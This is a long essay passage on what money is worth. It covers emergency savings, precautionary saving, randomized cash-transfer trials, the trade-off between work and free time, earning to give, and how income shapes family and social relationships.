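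But the cash is worth 80 only if its owner eventually spends it. A person who keeps waiting to learn what she wants may lose the chance to use it.

### A $900 repair

The neighbour who wanted to bring his brother over needed $1,800 for the visa and flight. Suppose he had saved $3,000. His brother arrives, and he has $1,200 left that he didn't need for the move. Six months later the gearbox fails in the car he drives to his warehouse job, and the garage wants $900. He pays, misses one shift and has $300 left. By saving $100 a month, he rebuilds his reserve in nine months.

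Suppose he had saved only the $1,800. No bank will lend to him, so he borrows $900 from a payday lender that charges $15 per $100, or $135, every two weeks. He has only $100 a month to spare, so he can't repay the $900 and keeps renewing the loan. After twelve weeks he has paid $810 in fees and still owes the $900. His spare income in that time was less than $300, so he has paid most of the fees with rent money. If he had refused the loan, he would have had no way to get to work.

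The $900 in the bank would have saved him far more than it could have earned in interest. His case is also another answer to de Jasay, who argued that a person with a fixed plan has no reason to want more money than the plan costs. Even if the price of a visa is fixed, nobody can list everything that might go wrong for the household afterwards.

*Financial Shocks, Emergency Savings, and Building Financial Resilience* (Fulford, Fox and Camaione-Lind, 2026) quotes the reporter Rukmini Callimachi on a woman named Audet, who began falling into debt when her car stopped working. She then faced thousands of dollars in medical bills for her Crohn's disease. She missed two rent payments, and then her landlord raised the rent by $248 a month.

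Many households have no such reserve. In the Federal Reserve's latest annual survey (2026), 63% of US adults said they would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, which leaves more than a third who would not. Even small sums seem to help. Marketplace's *For families, even a small amount in savings goes a long way* (2016) describes research by the Urban Institute, a think tank, on families who lose income or face another emergency. According to figures in Money, about 21% of families with less than $250 in savings missed a housing payment when their income was disrupted, compared with about 15% of those with $250 to $749. The data come from 2009 to 2012, when $250 bought more than it does now.

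Money already in the bank also seems to protect people better than money they could spare from each month's pay. JPMorganChase used account data from more than six million households to compare those with similar total amounts available in an average month. Households with more of that money in savings missed fewer payments than those with less saved but a lot of spare income. One likely reason is that spare income often disappears when an emergency comes, for instance when someone loses a job.

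None of these comparisons proves that the savings caused the difference. People who save may also be more careful about paying bills, or have steadier jobs and relatives who can help.

### Why uncertainty alone is a reason to save

Precautionary saving is economists' term for money people put aside because their future is uncertain. A household that expects a pay cut would save even if it knew the exact size of the cut. Only the extra it saves because it doesn't know the size is precautionary.

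Suppose a household earns $2,000 this month and is sure to earn $2,000 next month. Ignoring interest, it gains nothing by moving money from one month to the other. If next month will instead bring either $2,900 or $1,100, with equal chances, the average is still $2,000. But an extra dollar does much more good in a bad month, when it buys food, than in a good one.

Suppose the value of one more dollar is 1/c, where c is what the household spends that month, so halving its spending doubles the good that one more dollar does. A dollar is then worth about 82% more in the bad month than in a $2,000 month, and about 31% less in the good one. On average, a dollar carried into next month does about 25% more good than a dollar spent now, so the household should save.

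It should stop when the two are equal. If it saves s, this happens when

1/(2,000 − s) = ½ × [1/(2,900 + s) + 1/(1,100 + s)],

which gives s ≈ $185. The household saves $185 although it expects to earn exactly as much next month as this month. The figure depends on the assumed marginal value, and a household that could borrow cheaply, or whose relatives would step in, might sensibly save less in cash.

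### A thousand dollars a month for three years

Researchers can separate the effect of money from the effect of being a careful person by giving money to people chosen at random. In one of the largest American trials, the research organisation OpenResearch and two non-profits in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month, with no conditions, from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the $1,000 payments raised those incomes by about 40%. These payments were three times the monthly amount given to the higher-paid group in Baby's First Years, a trial with new mothers.

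The non-profits tried to make sure that people would not lose their benefits by taking the money. They excluded people on federal disability benefits or in subsidised housing, and Illinois passed a law protecting participants' other benefits (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). The trial therefore came close to the free disposal that the budget-set argument requires, at least under the official rules.

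Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that in the first year recipients of the money reported less stress and mental distress than the control group and had less trouble affording food. Stress fell by almost a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The difference in stress had gone by the second year, and by the end of the trial recipients were no better able to meet their food needs than the control group.

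Recipients' physical health did not improve in any year, although they used dentists, hospitals and emergency departments more. Miller and colleagues also found no effect on the health of children in recipients' households.

Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that the transfers helped recipients cope with shocks somewhat. Recipients' regular spending varied about 20% less from month to month, on the paper's measure. More of them had at least $100 in savings, they relied less on friends and family for financial help, and they felt better able to handle a major unexpected expense. But they felt no more secure about retirement or about whether their savings would last, and the improvement in how they rated their overall finances had faded by the third year.

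Recipients worked slightly less. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group. Their employment rate fell by 4.1 percentage points and they worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar the programme paid out, the household earned about 28 cents less. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the jobs of those who worked were no better than before. Using some of the money to work less may be a good choice, but the household can't also save those 28 cents for unforeseen needs.

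### Why the relief faded

Recipients built up very little in reserve. Over three years, each received $34,200 more than a member of the control group. Bartik and colleagues estimate that recipients' financial assets rose by only $1,000 to $2,300, and that their debts rose by about as much. They recorded an extra $310 a month of spending, mostly on food, rent, cars and other ordinary things. They think most of the money they couldn't trace also went on purchases the surveys missed.

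So the trial tested a higher income more than it tested a reserve. The neighbour with $1,200 in the bank still has it if his wages stop. A household that spends its extra $1,000 as it arrives can handle a $900 repair in most months, but it loses that protection when the payments end. Bartik and colleagues suggest that knowing this may be part of the reason recipients felt less secure about their finances in the third year, as the last payment approached.

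Some recipients had also taken on new costs. They moved house more often than the controls, paid more in rent and owed more on car loans. Miller and colleagues suggest that people may have had trouble keeping up these payments, and their central estimate for the third year was that recipients reported more stress than the controls. A better flat is a gain, but a tenant who signs a lease for $200 more a month has committed money she could otherwise have used for the gearbox.

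The approaching end of the payments can't fully explain why the improvement in stress disappeared, because it was gone by the second year, when recipients still had more than a year of payments left. Elizabeth Rhodes of OpenResearch says in Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024) that people who have lived with poverty for a long time have been through years of stress that a short-term infusion of cash "can't erase". This could explain why the relief was limited, but it doesn't explain very well why it came at once and then went away. People getting used to their new income would fit the timing better.

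The trial's first year fell during the pandemic, when extra money may have been especially useful, and wages for low-paid workers in both groups rose quickly afterwards. Prices rose by about 18% between the first payment and the last, so the final $1,000 bought roughly what $850 had bought at the start. That was still a large sum for these households, so inflation alone is unlikely to have eliminated the benefit.

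Relief doesn't always fade in this way. *Addressing Nutrition And Food Insecurity Among Black Households In Georgia* (2026) reports that 40% of people in a guaranteed income programme had high or marginal food security, meaning few or no problems getting enough food, compared with 14% of a comparison group. The benefit grew between the first year and the second. Some studies of lottery winners also report lasting gains in well-being, and a lottery prize, unlike a monthly payment, is often large enough to save.

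### When $2,000 brought no relief

In another trial, poor Americans who received a single payment reported no relief, even a week later. Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *How Effective Is (More) Money?*, randomised 5,243 people who had applied to a non-profit for pandemic aid. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 699 of them received $2,000, 1,374 received $500 and 3,170 received nothing. Median household income was about $1,000 a month, and the median balance in the bank accounts the researchers could see was 86 cents.

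The researchers surveyed participants one, six and fifteen weeks after the payment and combined their answers into four scores, for finances, psychological well-being, thinking and memory, and physical health. Both groups that received money scored slightly worse than the control group on finances, psychological well-being and physical health, by 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations, and no better on thinking and memory. The people who got $2,000 did not do measurably better than those who got $500.

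The researchers had asked 477 social scientists and policymakers to predict the results, and paid them for accuracy, but hardly any expected this. On average, they predicted that $2,000 would raise the financial score by 0.49 standard deviations after a week, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile.

The recipients do not seem to have wasted the money. Most said they would spend it on things like bills, groceries and transport. Among the 43% who shared their bank records, those given $2,000 spent about $82 more a day than the controls in the first two weeks, and within about a month their balances were no higher than anyone else's.

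The slightly negative results may be misleading, because only 80% of the control group answered any of the later surveys, compared with 90% of the $500 group and 88% of the $2,000 group. If the controls who dropped out were doing especially badly, the comparison would make the money's effect look worse than it was. Jaroszewicz and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But even under extreme assumptions about the missing people, they could rule out an improvement of more than 0.09 standard deviations in the $2,000 group's financial score. The evidence that the money did little to improve how people felt is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them feel worse.

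Their preferred explanation is that receiving some money, but not enough, made people more aware of what they still couldn't pay for. The control group said they needed another $828 on average to cover the next 30 days. People who had just received $500 said they needed $120 more than the control group did, and those who had received $2,000 said they needed $192 more than the control group. Recipients also thought about money more, felt more burdened by the needs of people outside their household, and found it more stressful to decide what to spend. The negative effects showed up mainly in questions about feelings, and recipients were no worse off on questions about things that someone could in principle count or check.

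In one model of how this could happen, a person has debts and other obligations, and one of them may have grown without her noticing. Checking takes time and effort, and bad news is unpleasant. With no spare money she has little reason to check, so she sticks to her old plan. A windfall makes checking worthwhile. She loses nothing by finding out if she had guessed the size of the problem correctly, but if she had been too optimistic, the bad surprise can outweigh the pleasure of the money.

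Suppose two women each think they owe $700 but actually owe $2,600. One receives $500, opens her letters, pays what she can and learns that she still owes $2,100. The other receives nothing, leaves her letters unopened and still believes she owes $700. In a survey that week, the first woman may well report feeling worse, even though she owes less.

The model predicts that a large enough payment would not cause this distress. It also predicts that people who feel worse at first should end up no worse off, and often better off, because they dealt with their debts sooner. Participants' debts averaged about $18,000, so $2,000 may have been too little to test the first prediction, and the trial was too short to test the second. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with these tests after designing the trial, and they say other causes may have contributed.

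The result is compatible with the budget-set argument, which is about the best a person could do with her money, not how she feels. Jaroszewicz and colleagues strongly suspect that nearly anyone would still take the $2,000 if offered it, even knowing that it might not make them feel better. However, the result counts against the idea that a poor household will feel secure as soon as it has a bit more cash. A reserve can pay for a broken gearbox, but it is less clear that $2,000 can make someone feel safe when she owes $18,000, and most of this money was gone within weeks.

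### What can go wrong with the money itself

A reserve also protects its owner only as long as it keeps its value and she can get at it. The most common problem is inflation. Suppose the neighbour keeps his $1,200 in a drawer for ten years while prices rise by 3% a year. The $900 repair then costs about $1,210. He hasn't spent any of his reserve, but it no longer covers a repair that would once have left him $300. *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (Federal Reserve, 2026), a survey report, found that a majority of adults thought price changes over the previous year had made their finances worse.

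Cash also has an opportunity cost. If investments return 5% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $16,300 in ten years, so keeping it in cash costs about $6,300. Holding some cash may still be worth that cost. In early 2020 the main index of large American companies fell by about a third in five weeks, as millions of people were losing their jobs. Anyone who had to sell shares then to pay the rent made the kind of forced sale that Menger described. But the case for holding more cash weakens as the amount grows. The first $1,200 covers the gearbox, while the fiftieth would probably sit unused for decades. If it were invested instead, its owner could usually afford to wait for share prices to recover.

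Most people keep their reserve in a bank, where it is a promise by the bank to pay them. In the summer of 2015, the Greek government closed the country's banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. A family with €5,000 in its account still owned the money, but would have needed fifteen days to withdraw €900. A court order or a fraud alert can also block a single person's account. This is a reason to keep a little cash at home, though it could be stolen or destroyed in a fire.

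Sometimes the currency itself fails. Zimbabwe gave up its own dollar in 2009 after hyperinflation, and in 2015 its central bank offered a flat five US dollars for any ordinary bank balance up to 175 quadrillion Zimbabwean dollars. People had already switched to US dollars and other foreign money, much as the traders Menger described moved towards whatever others would accept. Menger argued that money began as a social institution and was not created by governments, but that governments made it work better by guaranteeing the weight and purity of coins and settling which money counts as legal payment. Governments can also ruin money, and savers have little say in whether they do.

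A reserve protects one household by giving it a claim on other people's work, but this protection doesn't extend to everyone at once. Suppose a town's only garage can repair ten gearboxes a week and a cold spell breaks twenty. With $900 in the bank, the neighbour may be among the first ten. If all twenty owners receive another $1,000, the garage still repairs ten, probably at a higher price. Giving everyone more money mostly raises prices unless there are more goods or labour to buy. If the town has unemployed mechanics, the extra spending may bring them back to work.

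The cash trials could not measure this effect because a thousand recipients spread across nineteen counties, including those around Dallas and Chicago, are far too few to move rents or food prices. The results show what extra money did for people whose neighbours mostly didn't get any, and a programme that paid everyone might do less for each person.

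## When money is worth the cost of earning it

The people in the cash trials didn't have to work for their payments. Most people have to give up time to earn money, so they need to compare how much the pay would help them reach their goals with how much they could do toward those goals in the same time.

The dictionary-maker can make this comparison in entries. She pays the student $12.50 an entry. Suppose she can write three entries an hour herself. She breaks even on an evening shift that pays $37.50 an hour after tax, because each hour's pay buys three entries. At $30 an hour it buys only 2.4, so she should stay at home and write. At $45 it buys 3.6, so she should take the shift.

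In general, someone should work another hour only if

w × λ > v + c,

where w is her take-home pay for the hour and λ is the marginal value of a dollar to her. On the other side, v is the value of the best other use of the hour, and c is the cost of the work itself, such as fatigue or damage to her health. The answer usually changes as the hours add up. She buys the most useful things first, so λ falls, and free time becomes scarcer, so v rises. She should stop when the two sides are equal.

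People easily forget c. If the $45 shift tires her so much that she writes two fewer entries the next morning, she gains 3.6 entries and loses five.

Working very long hours may also be dangerous. The editorial *Working hours and cardiovascular disease* (2024) summarises reviews for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization that linked working 55 or more hours a week to a 17% higher risk of ischaemic heart disease and a 35% higher risk of stroke. If 20 in every 1,000 people working ordinary hours had a stroke over some period, a 35% increase would raise that to 27. The two organisations attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to long hours. But people who work 55 or more hours a week may differ from other workers in other ways that affect their health, so the hours may not explain the whole difference.

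Tired people also get less done. *Long working hours and health* (2021) lists poor sleep and lower work performance among the effects of overwork. A reader of Hallquist's post claimed that after three weeks of long hours, a programmer gets less done than in a 40-hour week, because an hour of work done while tired can create mistakes that take more than an hour to fix. Another reader thought the evidence was less clear.

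The value of an hour also depends on when it falls. If the best living speaker of the dialect is 91, the dictionary-maker may not be able to record him next year, however much she earns before then.

### How fast the value of a dollar falls

The household that saved $185 in the earlier example valued an extra dollar at 1/c, where c was its spending. On this assumption, the total value of all its dollars grows with the natural logarithm of income, so equal percentage rises in income do equal amounts of good.

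For someone on $20,000 a year, another $10,000 is worth ln(30,000/20,000) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405. For someone on $200,000, it is worth ln(210,000/200,000) = ln(1.05) ≈ 0.049, about an eighth as much. The richer person would need another $100,000 to gain as much as the poorer one gains from $10,000.

An extra dollar may lose value somewhat faster than the logarithmic assumption implies as income rises. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, the economists Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated the rate of decline using six surveys of happiness covering more than 50 countries. Their estimates imply that a dollar is worth between 15 and 22 times less to someone ten times richer, compared with ten times less on the logarithmic assumption.

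Other methods give very different answers. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (2024) used hypothetical choices and found that the rate of decline depended heavily on the kind of choice and was highest in choices that involved altruism. The factor of eight is only as accurate as the logarithm, which is a convenient approximation.

Suppose a lawyer on $300 an hour and a cleaner on $30 each work 2,000 hours a year and live on their pay. One more hour raises either income by 0.05%, so on the logarithmic assumption the extra pay does both of them the same amount of good. The lawyer earns ten times as many dollars, but each is worth a tenth as much to her. If Layard and his colleagues are right that the value of an extra dollar falls faster than this as income rises, she gains less than the cleaner does and has less reason to work late.

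### Goals with different prices

The logarithm is meant to describe someone who spends money on a general mix of things. Particular goals can behave very differently.

Some goals, such as a house deposit, require a minimum sum. If a bank requires $40,000, a buyer with $39,000 has good reason to take almost any overtime she can get, because the next $1,000 lets her buy the house. The first $1,000 is worth much less to someone who will probably never save more than $15,000, though he can still spend it on something else.

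A goal can require a minimum sum and gain little from anything beyond it. *Counterfactual Giving*, a draft paper by the philosopher Patrick Wu, describes a library that needs $20,000 to replace its old computers. A donor may sensibly prefer giving it $20,000 for certain to taking an even chance of giving it $50,000. The gamble is worth $25,000 on average, but the library may have no pressing use for the extra $30,000.

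Winning a sailing race depends on what other crews spend. New sails might make a boat a minute faster, but if every crew buys them, the boats finish in the same order and everyone is poorer. Each sailor may still have a good reason to work overtime to pay for the sails, because he would fall behind without them. Buyers bidding for the same few houses have a similar problem.

Doubling a donation can do about twice as much good. Wu points out that a $4,000 donation plausibly does four times as much good as a $1,000 one, whereas a $4,000 laptop isn't four times as nice as a $1,000 one. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023. A lawyer who gave away the entire median salary of $145,760 would raise that total by less than 0.00003%, far too little to use up the good opportunities. For such a donor, λ hardly falls, so an hour at $300 does ten times as much good as an hour at $30.

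Wu uses this difference to suggest a way of giving when income is uncertain. Suppose an engineer has a 25% chance of earning $200,000 this year and will otherwise earn $100,000. If she always gives 10%, she gives $12,500 on average. She could instead promise to give $50,000 in the good case and nothing in the bad one. Her average donation would be the same, but she would keep more money in the bad case, when she needs it more. The danger is that she gives nothing after a bad year and then breaks her promise after a good one. Wu also warns that overtime becomes less attractive when much of the extra pay goes to charity.

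### The lawyer and the cleaner

Hallquist's main example in *Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger* is a lawyer who earns $300 an hour and spends two hours a week cleaning her house. A cleaner would charge $30 an hour, or $60 a week. The lawyer earns that in 12 minutes, so hiring the cleaner would save her 108 minutes a week.

This works even if the lawyer is better at cleaning. If the cleaner needs three hours for the same job, the bill is $90, which the lawyer earns in 18 minutes. The cleaner has a comparative advantage in cleaning because he gives up less than she does by spending an hour on it.

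Tax makes the exchange worse, because the lawyer pays tax on her extra earnings but not on the housework she does for herself. Here is the same exchange for her and for an office worker on $40 an hour, assuming tax rates of 40% and 30% on the extra pay:

| | Lawyer | Office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour before tax | $300 | $40 |
| Pay per hour after tax | $180 | $28 |
| Work needed to pay the cleaner $60 | 20 minutes | 129 minutes |
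| Time gained from two hours' cleaning | 100 minutes | −9 minutes |

Without tax, the office worker would need 90 minutes to earn the $60 and would save half an hour. With tax, he is better off cleaning the house himself, unless he particularly hates cleaning.

Finding a cleaner takes time too. Hallquist accepts that working out who is competent and trustworthy takes effort, but notes that the effort is finite. If the lawyer spends five hours on interviews and instructions, she recovers them in three weeks. Someone who needs a single shelf put up may spend longer choosing a carpenter than the job would have taken.

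One reader found house cleaning a rather stereotypical example. Another, a software engineer who made small games as a hobby, offered a better one. He had no skill at drawing, so he hired artists online for what he thought was less per hour than a Californian house cleaner charges. He was buying art he couldn't have made himself, rather than saving time he would otherwise have spent drawing.

Money may also be worth more to people who have little free time. Wu compares an academic with 70 hours of leisure a week to a corporate lawyer with 20. He thinks an extra $25,000 would do more for the lawyer, even though she is richer, because she could spend it on housekeeping, food delivery or an earlier retirement. Others might think the academic would benefit more, having more time to enjoy the money. If Wu is right, though, some of the high pay in a demanding job only makes up for time the job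 took away.

### When nobody will buy one more hour

Unlike the lawyer in the example, most salaried people can't sell another 12 minutes of their time, as one of Hallquist's readers objected. If staying late brings in no extra pay, hiring a cleaner still frees two hours, but the $60 comes out of a fixed salary. The worker then has to decide whether the two hours are worth more to her than whatever else $60 would buy.

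Another reader replied that extra effort leads to promotion later. That may be true in some firms, but a third reader pointed out that a boss may not notice the long hours, or may take them as a sign of incompetence. Unpaid overtime also lowers the hourly wage. An $80,000 salary comes to $40 an hour for someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, but about $29 an hour for someone who works 55 hours a week.

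Most people have to choose between whole jobs. Suppose a woman earns $70,000 for a 40-hour week and is offered $95,000 for a 55-hour week. The new job pays $25,000 more for about 750 more hours a year, or about $33 an hour before tax. That is less than the $35 an hour she earns now, and the extra hours would come out of her evenings and weekends. She might still accept if the job led to a better one or if the extra $25,000 let her reach a threshold, such as a deposit.

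The quality of the working hours can also matter. On EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), the careers writer Benjamin Todd says that money makes people only a little happier, and that job satisfaction depends much more on how engaging the work is from hour to hour. That is a reason to accept lower pay for more engaging work, within limits. Hallquist points out that a job someone would do for nothing tends to pay badly, because other people would do it for nothing too. In Hallquist's worst case, a person becomes an academic for the life of the mind and ends up teaching bored students for roughly the minimum wage.

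### A disliked job and an early retirement

Whether Hallquist's plan for early retirement works depends mostly on how much the person spends. A common rule of thumb is that a retired person can safely spend 4% of her savings each year. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), the software engineer Jeff Kaufman applies this rule to his own household, for which about $1 million in savings would provide $3,300 a month.

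Suppose a woman can live on $40,000 a year, so she needs $1 million to retire. A job she hates would pay her $100,000 a year after tax, and one she likes would pay $60,000. If her investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, she can retire after a little over 12 years in the job she hates or almost 26 in the one she likes.

The hated job gives her about 13 extra years of freedom in return for 12 years of misery. This is a good exchange only if she would much rather be free than do the job she likes, because she gains very little from the extra freedom if she would happily have kept doing that job.

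The plan is also fragile. If she gets used to spending $60,000 a year, as her colleagues may, she needs $1.5 million and saves only $40,000 a year towards it, so she has to work for almost 22 years. The 4% rule comes from research on retirements of about 30 years, and hers might last 50. If she can safely spend only 3%, she needs just over 15 years even on her original budget. She could also fall ill before she finishes, and if a parent dies when she is 35, free time at 40 will come too late for her to see more of them. Some people also keep earning long after they have enough.

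Smaller versions of the plan are less risky, because people can find out whether they like the free time without waiting 12 years. Hallquist mentions a friend, a software consultant, who took a month off and later quit without another job lined up. She quit because she earned enough to work only part of the year and expected to find work easily.

### Earning to give

People whose main goal is to help others may have a reason to keep earning after they have met their own needs. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours popularised this strategy as "earning to give". Its guide *Earning to give* defines it as taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would, as long as the job does no harm, and donating much of the extra income to highly effective organisations. Donors typically give 20% to 50% of their salary.

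The idea is much older than the name. The eighteenth-century preacher John Wesley told Methodists to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels worked in textile management to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

The case rests partly on how much more good money does for the very poor. On EconTalk, Todd gives the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people who typically live on about $500 a year. A graduate on $70,000 who gives them 10% could double the income of 14 such people, ignoring the charity's costs. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, each recipient's wellbeing rises by ln(2) ≈ 0.693, while giving up $500 lowers the graduate's by about 0.007. The $500 therefore does nearly a hundred times as much good for the recipient as it would for the graduate.

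The other part of the case is comparative advantage. In 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*, Todd recalls that he originally wondered whether he could go into finance and give a charity twice what it would have paid him, so that it could hire two people. Kaufman did something like this at Google. In an example based on his career, 80,000 Hours compares the head of a charity, who earns $65,000, with an engineer who earns $250,000 and donates half. The donation nearly covers two such charity salaries, and the engineer keeps $125,000 to live on.

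Todd's other example is Fred Mulder, who considered social work as a student at Oxford but thought he would be terrible at it. On holiday in Paris he found a chest of Picasso prints, spent his graduate stipend on them and resold them at a profit. He became an art dealer, gave money away and founded a network of donors. Todd says this allowed tens of people to take charity jobs that would not otherwise have existed.

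Because money is liquid, donors can also change their minds about where to give and switch within a month. Someone who trains for ten years to work on one disease can't easily switch to another.

### Where the argument can fail

A donation does little good if there is nobody suitable to hire. 80,000 Hours says its salary comparison doesn't prove that Kaufman did more good at Google, since there may have been no good charity leaders who needed his money. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to help build an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He now donates much less, but thinks the change was well worth it because he sees many projects that mainly need dedicated people.

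The job itself may also do harm. The best-known case is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give. FTX collapsed in 2022, billions of dollars of customers' money went missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. 80,000 Hours had promoted him as an example and says it is ashamed of that. It now advises against harmful jobs even when the donations seem to outweigh the damage, partly because people who think they are the exception are almost always wrong. This advice is sensible because people have a financial incentive to see the damage their own jobs do as acceptable.

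The work may also change what a person wants. A new banker who plans to give away half her salary may become less willing to if all her friends are talking about Ferraris. 80,000 Hours recommends pledging publicly and spending time with other donors, and says that many people have kept to their plans over the past ten years. It worries more about those who become extremely rich, since they may do wrong to protect their fortunes.

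But people's goals often change, whatever their job. In *Long-term Donation Bunching?*, Kaufman says that idealists commonly become less focused on helping others as they get older, because they burn out, have children or lose motivation. This is a stronger argument against putting off donations than against earning to give, because someone who gives every year has already done some good by the time she loses interest, while someone who was saving to give later may have done none.

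### What its advocates say now

80,000 Hours still thinks many people should consider earning to give, but says it usually isn't the best way to do good. It suggests using earning to give as a baseline. A person can estimate how much she could donate from the best-paid harmless job she would do well in, and then look for work that would do more good than those donations.

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, have recently become more doubtful because they expect a lot of new money. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. If he already gives it $100,000 a year, another $100,000 would increase its funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year. Everybody's donations together can use up the good opportunities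 even if one person's donations are too small to do so.

In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) thinks it plausible that doubling the money in a field would make the next donation half as effective, as the logarithmic assumption also implies. He expects earning to give to become relatively less useful and recommends working directly on the problems instead. In *Predictable Updating About Funding In EA* (2026), he explains that by June he had become pickier about his own money-making side projects, such as sports betting. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further in *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* (2026), advising people who want to make a big difference to join or found a charity rather than earn to give.

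Much of the expected money would come from the AI company Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Canelakes points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that the size of the gifts depends on the share price. Before the sale, several people who replied to Bentham's Bulldog doubted that the money would come close to the expected amounts, and one said that rich people rarely keep such promises.

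Even if the money arrives, large donors can't always replace small ones. *We Need Unhobbled Donors* (2026) points out that American law caps direct gifts to political campaigns, at $7,000 per donor by its figures, so a campaign needs many donors rather than one rich one. Organisations that scrutinise AI companies also need money from people with no ties to those companies.

New funding may also miss some causes. One of Anschell's readers doubted that animal welfare would gain as much as AI safety, and a commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post called the situation in nuclear security "dire". Someone who wants to help in one of these fields can use a test from 80,000 Hours and ask an organisation she admires whether it would rather employ her or receive, say, $30,000 a year from her.

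## What money does for relationships

The neighbour's $1,800 brought his brother to live in the same city, but it didn't guarantee that they would get on. Money can't buy a friendship outright, but it can buy many of the things that help people stay close. People can also fall out over money.

### How money can help or harm

A couple with savings don't have to argue about which bill to leave unpaid when their car breaks down. They can hire a babysitter for $60 and spend an evening together. Money can also pay for a flight to see an ageing parent, or cover the extra $200 a month that a flat near old friends may cost.

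Money can also help someone leave a relationship, and who controls it can matter as much as how much there is. Suppose a woman wants to leave a partner who frightens her, and she needs $3,000 for a deposit and the first month's rent. She can leave this week if she has the money in her own account, but if her partner controls the only account, she may be stuck even if the household is rich.

Earning money takes time, so a couple who can afford a babysitter may both work until nine. Unequal incomes can also strain a friendship. If someone on $200,000 suggests a $2,000 skiing weekend, a friend on $30,000 has to refuse, borrow or let the richer one pay. The swimmer who won $2 million had cousins asking for loans, and he may start to wonder whether an old schoolfriend has phoned for the same reason. Much smaller sums can add to this pressure, as the $500 and $2,000 payments did in the pandemic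 trial.

### Who richer people spend their time with

*Social Class and Social Worlds* (Bianchi and Vohs, 2016) found that Americans with higher incomes see more of their friends and less of their relatives and neighbours than otherwise similar people with lower incomes. In one of its two national surveys, 29,399 people said how often they spent a social evening with each group. Bianchi and Vohs adjusted for age, marital status, household size, working hours and other differences, and compared people whose household income was one standard deviation above average with people one standard deviation below. The richer group spent about 6 fewer evenings a year with relatives, 10 fewer with neighbours and 6 or 7 more with friends.

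In the other survey, 88,627 people reconstructed how they had spent the previous day. After similar adjustments, the richer group spent 26 fewer minutes a day with family, 22 more with friends and 10 more alone.

Without the adjustments, this second survey shows nearly the opposite: richer people spend more time with family and less time alone. They are more likely to be married, and married people spend far more time with family. Adjusting for marriage makes sense if we want to compare a married surgeon with a married bus driver. But if money helps some people to marry, the adjustment hides one way money brings them company.

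Bianchi and Vohs think people with little money spend more time on relatives and neighbours because they may need their help. A neighbour can look after a sick child, and a sister can offer a spare room after a job loss, while a richer person can pay for childcare or housing. Consistent with this, recipients in the three-year cash trial relied less on friends and family for financial help.

But both surveys are correlational, and causation could run the other way, since people who care less about company may put more effort into their careers. The surveys also measured how much time people spent together, not how good it was. In a 2016 interview on KRCU, an American public radio station, Bianchi suggested that money may let wealthy people limit contact with some of their relatives. A woman who sees her mother twice a week because she needs the childcare may enjoy it less than one who chooses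 to visit once a month.

People who worked longer hours also spent fewer evenings in each of the three kinds of company. Long hours may leave less time for other people, although people with few friends may also be more willing to work late.

### How a lack of money may damage a family

Psychologists have a more detailed account of what happens inside a household, called the Family Stress Model. Researchers developed it from studies of American families in the Great Depression and on farms in Iowa. It describes a chain of causes:

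1. Low income causes hardship, such as unpaid bills and too little food.
2. Hardship makes parents anxious and depressed.
3. Distressed parents get on worse with each other, and they become harsher and less attentive with their children.
4. The children behave worse and do less well at school.

The parents' relationship and their parenting also affect each other. Outside circumstances, such as having a helpful grandmother or living on a dangerous street, can weaken or strengthen any of the links.

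If the model is right, giving a poor family money should improve each stage in turn. Many studies have found the correlations it predicts, but these can't show that money would cause the improvements. For example, a depressed parent may lose her job, in which case the distress caused the low income.

### A thousand mothers with newborns

Baby's First Years tested the model by giving mothers money. Between May 2018 and June 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers in the maternity wards of 12 hospitals in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and the Twin Cities. All had reported incomes below the federal poverty line. The researchers chose 400 of them at random to receive $333 a month and gave the other 600 $20 a month, on a debit card labeled "4MyBaby". The mothers could spend the money however they liked.

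*Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* (Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) reports results from when the children were one, two and three. The larger payment raised household income by about $2,850 a year. The table gives its effects on some other outcomes, averaged over the ages at which the researchers measured them.

| Stage of the model | Measure | Effect in standard deviations | In the predicted direction? |
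|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | Trouble affording food | +0.06 | no |
| Hardship | Worry about expenses | +0.07 | no |
| Distress | General stress | +0.09 | no |
| Distress | Stress about parenting | +0.15 | no |
| Distress | Depression | +0.05 | no |
| Relationships | Quality of romantic relationship | −0.14 | no |
| Relationships | Quality of co-parenting | −0.12 | no |
| Parenting | Activities with the child | +0.15 | yes |

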